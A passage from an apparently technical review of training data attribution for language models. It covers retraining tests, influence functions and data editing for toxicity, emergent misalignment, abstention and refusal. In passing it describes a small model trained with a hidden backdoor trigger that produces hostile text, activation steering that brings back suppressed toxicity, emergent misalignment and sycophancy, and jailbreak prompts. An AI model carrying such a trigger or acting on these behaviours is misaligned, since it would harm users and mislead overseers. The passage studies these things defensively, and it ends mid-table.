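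The number of sentences searched also affects how well a method appears to work. TRAK scored 0.401 out of 1 at finding supporting sentences among 300 wrong candidates per fact, but only 0.001 when searching 19.6 million sentences. Good results on a small set of candidates may therefore be weak evidence that a method can search a real training corpus well.

### From reading lists to defined features

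In all these studies, someone has to decide what the top documents have in common with the query. *Under the Influence* argues that a document may score highly because of a different feature that often occurs alongside the one the reader noticed. For example, the scene with Hal contains an AI facing abandonment, but it also contains dialogue, a countdown and a plea to stay, and the ranking alone cannot show which of these raised the score.

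*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) leaves less to the reader by choosing the features in advance. It studies how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, refuses harmful requests. The method fits a regression that predicts refusal from 75 harm-related features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The method then estimates how each training example shifts the regression, which gives a score for the example and shows which features it affects.

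In the fitted regression, features for religious stereotyping, descriptions of protected groups and argumentative framing predicted that the model would comply. The paper attributes this to the base model's failure to reliably refuse such requests. The method also picked out training examples that mainly affected features they were not meant to change. Safety researchers could inspect or rewrite these examples, but the paper leaves testing such changes to future work. The regression only approximates the model's behaviour, so an example that shifts its prediction may not change actual refusals by the same amount.

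Investigators can also choose which attribution method to use. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) argues that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete view of which data mattered. It also warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. This is a particular risk in disputes about the origin of a harmful output, because outsiders often lack the weights and training data needed to repeat the analysis.

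## Tests of influence scores against retraining

A list of influential documents can look plausible even if the model didn't depend on them. The direct test is to change the training data, retrain and compare the models. Researchers who have done this report anything from near-perfect agreement with influence scores to almost none. Much of the difference comes from which data they removed and what they measured.

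### An early negative result

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with a network small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, so a poor result could not be due to a poor approximation of it. The network classified flowers in the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of 150 plants. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared influence scores with the effect of deleting a training example and continuing to train. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. They calculated these correlations from only the top sixth of the training examples, at most 25 flowers, so a few changes in the order could alter the results considerably.

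In a six-layer network for handwritten digits, the scores of the most influential images still correlated with the results of retraining when the network was trained with weight decay. Deeper networks often did worse, and the results depended heavily on the test image. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, even retraining gave noisy results.

Later work has reinterpreted these results more than it has overturned them. Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement in image networks to differences between the two counterfactuals, not to errors in the calculation. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to the 2020 experiments and examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the scores. The effect of width depends on the set-up. Zhang and Zhang got better agreement from wider networks, but they penalised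 distance from the starting parameters and used the exact deletion formula.

Researchers have also changed the tests. Many now remove groups of examples, average over several training runs, or keep more of the training run fixed.

### Seed noise and single examples

These changes matter because the effect of removing one document can be much smaller than the random variation between training runs. Suppose the log-probability of a reply has a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, because the starting parameters and batch order are random, and that removing one document lowers the log-probability by 0.0005 on average. The difference between one model trained with the document and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, roughly 140 times the effect. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the effect would take 80,000 runs with the document and 80,000 without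 it.

Suppose that 1,000 documents each have an effect of this size and that the effects add up. Removing all of them lowers the log-probability by 0.5, about seven times the noise. A single pair of runs would probably reveal a drop that large, so perfectly accurate scores would look good in this test even though they would look useless in the first.

However, group tests are less demanding. If half of the 1,000 documents had no effect, the drop would still be 0.25, or 3.5 times the noise. A researcher could conclude that the method had found influential text and not notice that half of its choices were wrong.

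### Training the finished model further

Another way to reduce the noise is to start every run from the same finished model. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose these runs as the standard for testing influence scores when someone has a model's final weights but can't repeat its training, as is common with downloaded models. They argue that in this case one can measure only how sensitive the model is to an example now, not how much the example contributed to the model.

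To measure this sensitivity, Wei and colleagues continued training without one example and recorded the loss on a test example. They repeated this for 50 or 100 training examples and subtracted the average result from each, which largely cancels the effect of training for longer. They also averaged over 100 random batch orders. Their models were small networks for tabular data, an image classifier, and a version of BERT they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

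The gradient dot product usually matched the first stage of further training better than influence functions did, but the match got worse as training continued. Influence functions that used an iterative solver gave a steadier match, though never as close as the dot product's best. EK-FAC did about as well as or better than the LiSSA solver on images and text, but mostly worse on tabular data. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data.

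SOURCE's factor for K training steps, (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, helps explain why the dot product does well only at first. With a learning rate η of 0.01, the factors for curvatures σ of 10 and 0.1 are 0.0095 and 0.0100 after one step, which is close to the equal weighting that the dot product uses. After 100 steps they are 0.10 and 0.95, close to the 0.09 and 0.91 that the influence formula gives with damping of 1. The best method therefore depends partly on how long the tester continues training, and Wei and colleagues leave the right amount as an open question. The effect may be too small to measure if training is too short, but the result no longer describes the original model if training goes on too long.

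Averaging over more batch orders increased the agreement for every method and dataset, although sometimes only slightly, so some of the apparent error in the scores was noise in the reference.

### Accounting for the optimiser

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an even narrower test. They remove an example from a single training step, repeat the rest of the run with the same batches, and measure the change in the final loss. This avoids most seed noise and suits trajectory-based methods such as unrolled differentiation.

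The main finding of Deng and colleagues is that the usual formulas assume the wrong optimiser. The formulas assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is proportional to the gradient, but most modern language models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and its square and uses them to set the size of each parameter's step. Removing an example changes both averages, so it also affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the method that includes these effects. The table gives its rank correlation with the measured changes.

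| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

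Using the right optimiser helped in every setting, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the digit classifier and the Llama model. The method treats each update as a linear function of the parameters, which is less accurate when the updates are large. The errors also build up as training continues, so examples from early in a long run are much harder to score. For examples in the last few steps, the AdamW scores ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates the team tested on digits.

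Deng and colleagues also saw this trade-off when they used the scores to choose training data during a run. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's later effect but adds more error. On handwritten digits, the best look-ahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴.

The team also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On the digit networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. If it works equally well for language models, researchers could use an estimate like this to identify which scores not to trust.

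### Removing a property from the training text

In *Under the Influence*, a team at the IT University of Copenhagen tested whether a method finds the text from which a language model learned something, which none of the tests above shows. They chose a property and split the corpus into sentences with and without it. They then trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without the property. If only the first model handled the property correctly, it had probably learned it from the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

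The team trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They tested four grammatical patterns with pairs of sentences, only one of which was correct:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Word order in questions (wh-island effects): "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
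- Negative polarity items, which usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. With 5.6 billion training tokens, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on negative polarity items and from 58.7% to 44.5% on questions. Accuracy on reflexives also fell to chance or below. Removal had much less effect on accuracy for quantifiers after "there", possibly because the pattern is easy to learn and the filter missed some examples.

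World facts were harder to isolate. The team used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, and trained a second pair of models on Wikipedia because the first corpus contained few of the facts. They tested only facts whose entities appeared together at least ten times in the corpus. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. This lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% with the first corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% with Wikipedia. The full model got 52 facts right that the filtered model got wrong when both were trained on the first corpus, and 261 when both were trained on Wikipedia.

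The team then tested three influence approximations (normalised gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC) on these facts and on the sentence pairs that only the full model got right. Each method ranked about 5 million sampled sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. For the best of the three methods, the table gives the share of each query's top ten sentences that had the target property.

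| Property | Best influence method | Compared with BM25 keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | Up to 86% | Better |
| Word order in questions | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | Up to 51% | Better |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | Much worse (BM25 found 100%) |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 35% | Better |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Better |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 probably got a perfect result on reflexives because the two test sentences differ in a single pronoun, and searching for that pronoun finds the right kind of sentence. The test design also puts BM25 at a disadvantage on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" cancels the word "Paris" and leaves only the two countries as search terms. BM25 did much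 better on facts when it ranked text for the correct sentence alone.

Many of the other top sentences contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts, 19% of K-FAC's top ten results on Wikipedia contained both entities and 66% contained a single entity. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team attributes this to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

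The team trained each model only once on each amount of data, so some differences between patterns may be due to the random seed. They also did not retrain without the partly relevant sentences, so these could be real influences or mistakes that happen to look reasonable.

### Retraining without the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a retraining test on sentences that ranked as influential for a grammatical pattern but didn't contain it. They trained five language models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. The models differed only in their starting parameters. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they ranked the training sentences by influence using EK-FAC and excluded those that contained the pattern, which they identified with handwritten rules. They called the top 60,000 remaining sentences,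 about 2.5% of the corpus, the indirect evidence.

They then removed these sentences and retrained the model from the same starting parameters, keeping the remaining sentences in the same order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries according to BM25. For the five patterns with enough direct examples, they also removed 60,000 of those examples at random. The validation took 270 retrained models and about 5,700 GPU-hours.

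Removing the indirect evidence hurt accuracy more than removing the matched random sentences for every pattern in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged across patterns from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the BM25 sentences also hurt accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence, so shared vocabulary can't explain the result. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another pattern's evidence.

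Removing the direct examples did less damage than removing the indirect evidence, but this comparison is uneven. The team removed the highest-scoring indirect sentences but a random sample of the direct ones, which left many other direct examples in the corpus. Comparing the highest-scoring sentences of each kind would be fairer.

The indirect evidence often shared part of the pattern's grammatical structure. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, these sentences met the filters' structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random group. In one test pair, the choice is whether a group of patients "didn't investigate themselves" or "itself". One influential sentence for this pattern, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the pronoun but lacks the relative clause that makes the test sentence difficult.

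This is good evidence that influence scores can find groups of pretraining sentences with a real effect, but weaker evidence about grammar in general, because the queries and test pairs came from the same sentence templates. The effect was largest for patterns the models had not learned well. On one type of question, the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Removing sentences may only have shifted the models' preferences about the templates. The experiment doesn't show whether the scores predicted the size of each effect or which individual sentences mattered.

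### Choosing what to measure

Both grammar studies compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one. Subtracting the influence on "The boy hurt herself" from the influence on "The boy hurt himself" removes much of the influence that comes from what the sentences share, such as the words "boy" and "hurt".

The Copenhagen team also tried ranking text by its influence on the correct sentence alone, without comparing it to the influence on the incorrect one. The two rankings were fairly similar for quantifiers, questions and facts, but the comparison was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. A search based on a single output could therefore miss the relevant text even with a good approximation to the Hessian.

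Dai and colleagues could not use accuracy directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of correct answers unchanged and the gradient is then zero. They used a smooth substitute instead. If m is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, the loss is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

The gradient weights each sentence pair by σ(−m), where m is the margin by which the model prefers the correct sentence. The weight is 0.5 when the model has no preference and about 0.05 when m is 3, so the search concentrates on pairs where the model is unsure or wrong. This makes it easier to find data that could change an answer, but gives less weight to the training text that supports the model's most secure knowledge.

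### Finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reach a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In one experiment, they mixed 20 examples of harmful instructions and replies with 230 harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests after training on this mixture, compared with fewer than 1% after training only on harmless examples.

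The harmful examples clearly mattered as a group, and Li and colleagues checked whether attribution methods ranked them first. For Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful for 0.1% of queries with the gradient dot product, 0.3% with LiSSA and 7.3% with DataInf, another approximation to influence functions. Picking at random would give 8%. For Mistral, the figures were between 10% and 21%. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts, ranked a harmful example first for at least 96% of queries on both models.

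However, the simple method was less successful at finding the whole group. On Mistral, its top 20 contained on average about three of the 20 harmful examples, compared with about two for the influence methods.

These scores don't show whether influence functions would predict retraining, because Li and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing individual examples. The 20 harmful examples may be largely interchangeable, in which case removing any one would change little, even though removing all 20 restores the refusals. Saturation may also have left these examples with small gradients by the end of training. A method that compares activations can still identify them because they resemble the query.

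These explanations don't make the rankings useful for finding harmful data. For a request about insider trading, two of the influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. A result below chance also suggests a systematic problem, not just noise. A few harmless examples with large gradients may have caused it, and normalisation might have offset their effect. The influence methods did much better at sorting arithmetic problems by type, where the top-ranked example was in the right class at least 94% of the time.

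Li and colleagues blame errors in the inverse-Hessian-vector product, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, arguing that a change in the parameters need not change the model's behaviour. This is true, but the factor ∇φ in the formula already gives a score of zero to a change that doesn't affect the measured quantity. A more serious problem is that the loss on one harmful reply may be a poor measure of whether the model refuses. Comparing the harmful reply with a refusal, as the grammar studies compare two sentences, would test this explanation.

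Li and colleagues used a tiny dataset and different approximations, measured a different quantity, and looked for a chosen category instead of testing whatever the method ranked highest. Because of these differences, the contrast with the grammar studies doesn't show that influence functions work for pretraining and fail for fine-tuning.

### Agreement between attribution methods

Choosing the wrong method would matter less if several methods gave similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven language models on five datasets. The methods use gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from another model, or shared words. The comparison covers 1,000 documents for each model and dataset.

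Methods that use different kinds of information mostly gave different rankings. Gradient and embedding methods had almost no rank correlation. Gradient similarity and influence functions with an approximate inverse Hessian also had a negligible correlation, although both start from the same gradients. Adding the inverse Hessian therefore changed the rankings a great deal, and one method's success is weak evidence that the other will work.

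The paper also reports that one gradient method's scores could often predict which of two documents another gradient method would rank higher. It takes this as a sign that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings have a low correlation. But the test fits a separate regression for each query, and the regression can reverse the order given by the scores. Suppose two methods agree on 80% of document pairs for one query and 20% for another. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) are 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero, but the regression can be right 80% of the time on both queries. High predictability therefore doesn't mean that one method can replace the other, because a user would first need to know for which queries to reverse the order.

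Without retraining, the comparison can't show which ranking is closer to the truth. Two methods could also agree because they make the same mistake.

### From small models to large ones

Dai and colleagues suggest that their results may carry over to larger models. They cite a 2025 finding by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. If so, researchers could test a change to the data on a small model before paying for a large training run.

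This doesn't guarantee that the same documents rank highest in both models. Two models could both get better at code when trained on more of it while depending on different files for a particular answer. Grosse and colleagues saw a shift from shared words to shared themes in larger models, which suggests that individual rankings do change.

In the Copenhagen study, the methods found the target sentences for reflexive pronouns more often in models trained on less text. According to K-FAC, models trained on more text relied more on related constructions. For the other three patterns, the amount of text made only a modest difference. The team used a larger network for the largest amounts of text, so these results don't separate the effect of model size from that of more data. Both grammar studies retrained models far smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model Grosse and colleagues were studying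 when they found the scene with Hal.

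## Changing model behaviour by editing influential data

Some researchers use influence scores to decide which training examples to remove, reweight or rewrite, and then check whether the retrained model behaves differently. A change in the intended direction shows that the ranking was useful, but not that each score correctly estimated the effect of giving that example slightly more weight. A simpler way of choosing examples might have worked just as well.

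### Removing and penalising toxic text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, first tried deleting influential training examples. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and looked for the text that made toxic completions more likely. One completion can't represent every kind of toxicity, so they averaged the gradients of many completions that the classifier Detoxify had marked as toxic. They then removed the training examples with the highest influence scores and retrained the model from scratch.

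Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by 21%. Coalson and colleagues concluded that standard influence functions do not work for this purpose, and developed a method called IF-Guide:

1. Subtract the average gradient of harmless completions from that of toxic ones, so that punctuation and common words no longer score highly.
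2. Score each token separately. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its influence divides in the same way, and a few toxic words in a long document can stand out.
3. Give priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens, and select those tokens and their immediate neighbours until the selection reaches 2% of all training tokens.
4. Train the model to make the selected tokens less likely while it learns the rest of the text as usual.

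If T is the set of selected tokens and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j, the loss in the last step is

−Σ log pⱼ (for j not in T) + λ Σ log pⱼ (for j in T)

with λ = 1. Deleting a token changes its weight in the loss from 1 to 0, while the penalty changes it from 1 to −1. By the influence formula, the penalty should have twice the effect of deletion. But the formula describes small changes, and a model can keep making a token less likely without ever reaching a minimum, so over a whole training run the penalty can have a much larger effect.

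The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The toxicity score is the highest Detoxify score among 25 completions of each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Method | Toxicity score | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Removing text with banned words | 0.458 | 44.8% | 18.5 |
| Removing text that Detoxify marks as toxic | 0.375 | 35.7% | 18.6 |
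| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 0.437 | 43.3% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.162 | 13.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 6.5% | 22.2 |

DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Reward-augmented decoding leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model to steer its output away from toxic tokens. IF-Guide did best on this benchmark for all four models the team trained from scratch, but reward-augmented decoding did better on two other benchmarks, which contain mostly non-toxic prompts.

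IF-Guide also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity by up to 29% (for Llama-3.2-1B). Applying it to models that had already finished training raised perplexity by at most 0.5% and reduced toxicity scores by a factor of between 3.0 and 4.9.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from influence functions. The two filters removed whole documents, whereas IF-Guide penalised tokens, and no baseline penalised tokens chosen by a classifier or at random. When the team only removed text, filtering with the Detoxify classifier lowered Pythia-160M's toxicity score by 39%, more than removing half the data according to influence.

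Detoxify also helped both to choose the queries and to judge the results. With a different classifier, which detects implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the score for Pythia-1B fell by a factor of 2.2 instead of 5.0. IF-Guide still did better than the other methods on this measure.

Coalson and colleagues also examined the trained models' internals. On prompts where the ordinary model predicted a toxic word, the IF-Guide model gave such words an average probability of at most 0.004 at every layer. But when the team found a direction in the IF-Guide model's activations that separated toxic from harmless prompts and subtracted a large multiple of it, every prompt led to a toxic completion. This suggests that the model had learned how to produce toxic text but had also learned to suppress it.

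### Measuring influence on a concept

Coalson and colleagues subtracted a harmless query to keep ordinary words from dominating the scores. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead replaced the probability of the reply with the strength of a concept inside the model.

They represent a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can supply this direction, and so can a feature from a sparse autoencoder. If a(x) is the list of activations on input x, the strength of the concept is φ(x) = v·a(x). The influence of training example z on this strength is

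I(z) = −∇φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Only φ has changed, so the method still needs EK-FAC and a gradient for every training example.

Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper methods by simplifying this formula in stages:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product −∇φ(x)ᵀ∇L(z).
2. Use the chain rule to write this as −vᵀM∇ₐL(z), where ∇ₐL(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. M is J(x)J(z)ᵀ, where J contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters.
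3. Replace M with the identity matrix, which leaves −vᵀ∇ₐL(z).
4. Replace −∇ₐL(z) with the difference between two sets of activations, one for the training reply y and one for the reply y′ that the model would have given to the same prompt p. The score becomes v·[a(p, y) − a(p, y′)], which earlier researchers had introduced as Projection Difference.
5. Leave out the model's own reply. The score is now v·a(p, y), which Kowal and colleagues call Vector Filter.

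M is an empirical neural tangent kernel between x and z, with the layer's activations as the outputs. Replacing it with the identity removes all information about how learning from z would affect the model on x, so the kernel's eigenmodes don't affect the results of the two methods that need the least compute. Kowal and colleagues call these methods first-order approximations, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that the discarded terms are small, so experiments are needed to determine whether the methods are good enough.

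The last step also removes the comparison with the model's own replies. Suppose the concept has strength 5 in one training reply and 3 in another, and the model's own replies would have strengths of 4.8 and 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would probably change the model little. Projection Difference gives the examples scores of 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second higher.

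Vector Filter and Projection Difference are much faster than the two gradient methods, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions. For 1,000 training examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds and Projection Difference took 142, while Concept Influence took 1,170 and ordinary influence functions took 1,161. Vector Filter was more than 20 times as fast as either gradient method. These times don't include computing the inverse Hessian.

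### Filtering data that causes emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets containing biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. Half of each dataset was good examples. Another language model scored the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or for sycophancy.

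The team ranked the training examples with four methods, removed those at the top or the bottom, and retrained. Removing the top examples lowered the trait score substantially, while training only on them raised it. Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, but about 10 after training on an influential subset of 10–20%. The bad examples evidently had a stronger effect when mixed with fewer good ones.

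Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for Qwen's evil score. Vector Filter and Projection Difference beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets, where the training examples resembled the evaluation. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on those two datasets. But on the maths mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum contains little that looks malicious, so a method that uses only activations may have nothing to detect, while a gradient can still reflect what the model would learn from the mistake.

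The choice of φ strongly affected the rankings. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same training gradients and inverse Hessian, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the datasets.

Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with Concept Influence on a reply that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech laws. They grouped the training examples by sparse autoencoder features and added up the influence in each group. The leading groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under ordinary influence functions, and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. Concept Influence therefore partly solves the problem with the shutdown query, where readers couldn't tell which part of the reply a passage had affected. Removing whole groups also changed the evil score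 more when the team ranked them by Concept Influence.

In a small test, the team used Concept Influence to look for a hidden trigger in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a certain tag appeared. They compared the model's internal features before and after this training, selected the new ones, and ranked the training data by its influence on them. This did not require knowing the trigger in advance. The ranking had an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

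These experiments show that the rankings can find data worth removing, but they don't test the counterfactual in the formula. The score estimates how a small change in a training example's weight would affect the strength of a concept on one input, whereas the experiments measured how a judge assessed the model's answers after large parts of the dataset were removed. Since half of the examples were bad by design, ranking them by how harmful they looked could also have done well on several of the datasets.

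### A simple filter on real conversations

Kowal and colleagues then studied OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B-Base on all the English conversations raised its score on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The team ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to the evil score and trained new models on only those ranked safest.

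Vector Filter gave the best result. A model trained on the safest 5% of the data scored 67 for following instructions, the same as a model trained on the full dataset, and had an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on subsets larger than 10%. It did slightly worse on very small subsets, but that difference was within the margin of error.

This result is useful for anyone preparing a fine-tuning dataset, but it is evidence that influence functions aren't needed for that. The most successful method uses no training gradients or Hessian, and a developer can run it before any fine-tuning. The evil scores were low throughout and rose as the team added more data, so training on less data may explain part of the improvement. The natural comparison is training on a random 5% of the conversations.

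Kowal and colleagues recommend gradient methods when the fine-tuning data differ greatly from the situations in which the bad behaviour appears, and probes when the two are similar. Someone looking for openly malicious text would therefore use probes, which take less compute, and keep influence functions for examples whose effect isn't apparent from reading them.

Probes have also worked on data that nobody had deliberately corrupted. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) uses activations, rather than influence functions, to trace a harmful behaviour in the language model OLMo 2 to flaws in the pairs of replies used for DPO. Filtering out the identified examples reduced the behaviour by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected replies in those examples reduced it by 78%, but modestly reduced the model's abilities at larger scale. The result suggests that changing an example's training signal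 can be more effective than removing the example.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

An intervention can fail because it changes the wrong examples or because it changes them in the wrong way. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, separated the two by applying different changes to the same influential examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned each of four base models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 examples of instructions and replies.

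For each model, they used EK-FAC to rank the examples by influence on the log-probability of 300 abstentions. They took the 1,600 highest-ranked and the 1,600 lowest-ranked examples, each 2.5% of the data. One high-ranked example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from *Alice in Wonderland* with a refusal. A low-ranked example paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a reply that compared them anyway.

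The team retrained the models after deleting a group of examples, doubling its weight, or replacing its replies with stock sentences. These sentences were either refusals to answer or statements that the model was ready to comply. The instructions and the order of the training data stayed the same. For comparison, the team made the same changes to random groups of examples.

Deleting or upweighting examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights or numbers of examples did not produce a consistent trend. Rewriting the replies worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the team replaced a group's replies with abstentions.

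| Model | No change | Random group rewritten | High-ranked group rewritten | Low-ranked group rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replies that agreed to comply had the opposite effect, and rewriting 3,200 examples generally had a larger effect than rewriting 800. The models also abstained wrongly a little more often. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with the high-ranked group and to 68% with the low-ranked group.

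The effects changed during training. Rewriting the high-ranked group often produced a large early shift that later faded, while the effect of rewriting the low-ranked group tended to appear slowly and was still growing at later checkpoints. Gemma3-4B was an exception, since its high-ranked group had the larger effect by the end. Testing at a single checkpoint could therefore be misleading about which group matters more.

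### Why rewriting can work when deletion does not

The influence formula can also describe a rewritten example. Replacing z with z′ removes 1/n of weight from one and gives it to the other, so the predicted change in φ is

[I(z′) − I(z)]/n

Deletion changes φ by −I(z)/n, which is small if the model already predicts the original reply well. A reply the model predicts poorly has a larger gradient, so I(z′) can be much larger than I(z). In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2 and 6, deleting the 2 raises the mean by 0.5, while replacing it with 12 raises the mean by 3.33. For the mean, the formula gives the replacement's effect exactly, because the number of examples stays the same.

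Luo and colleagues confirmed the direction of this change for their rewritten examples by recalculating each score with the new reply, keeping the trained model and the Hessian fixed. Scores rose for both groups, and many examples in the low-ranked group went from negative to positive. But the team chose which examples to rewrite using I(z), the score for the original reply, so the success of rewriting doesn't confirm what I(z) predicts about changing that reply's weight. The deletion and upweighting experiments tested that prediction more directly and gave it little support.

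Deletion failed for Luo and colleagues, whereas in the grammar experiments by Dai and colleagues, removing a similar share of the data clearly hurt models trained from scratch. Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models that may already have been able to abstain, and training on the remaining 62,400 examples may have had much the same effect as training on the deleted ones.

Influence scores were still useful for choosing what to rewrite. On OLMo2-1B, they gave larger and more lasting effects than TRAK, gradient similarity, gradient size, loss or a linear probe, most of which stayed closer to random selection. The advantage over gradient similarity is some of the best evidence here that the inverse Hessian adds practical value.

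The probe looked for signs in the model's activations that a question was unanswerable. It worked well when the new replies were compliant, at least early in training, but poorly when they were abstentions. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of the examples it selected already contained abstentions, which left little to change. The influential examples were also more closely related to unanswerable questions than the average example was, but they weren't the most closely related.

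When the new replies were abstentions, ignoring the sign of the influence score worked about as well as using it. The sign is essential to the counterfactual, so a method that works without it seems to find examples where a new reply would have a large effect, regardless of what the model learned from the old one.

### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the model's safety score on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of attempts to get round safeguards. The score was 0.792 with the original data.

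| Change to the examples | High-ranked group | Low-ranked group | Random group |
|---|---|---|---|
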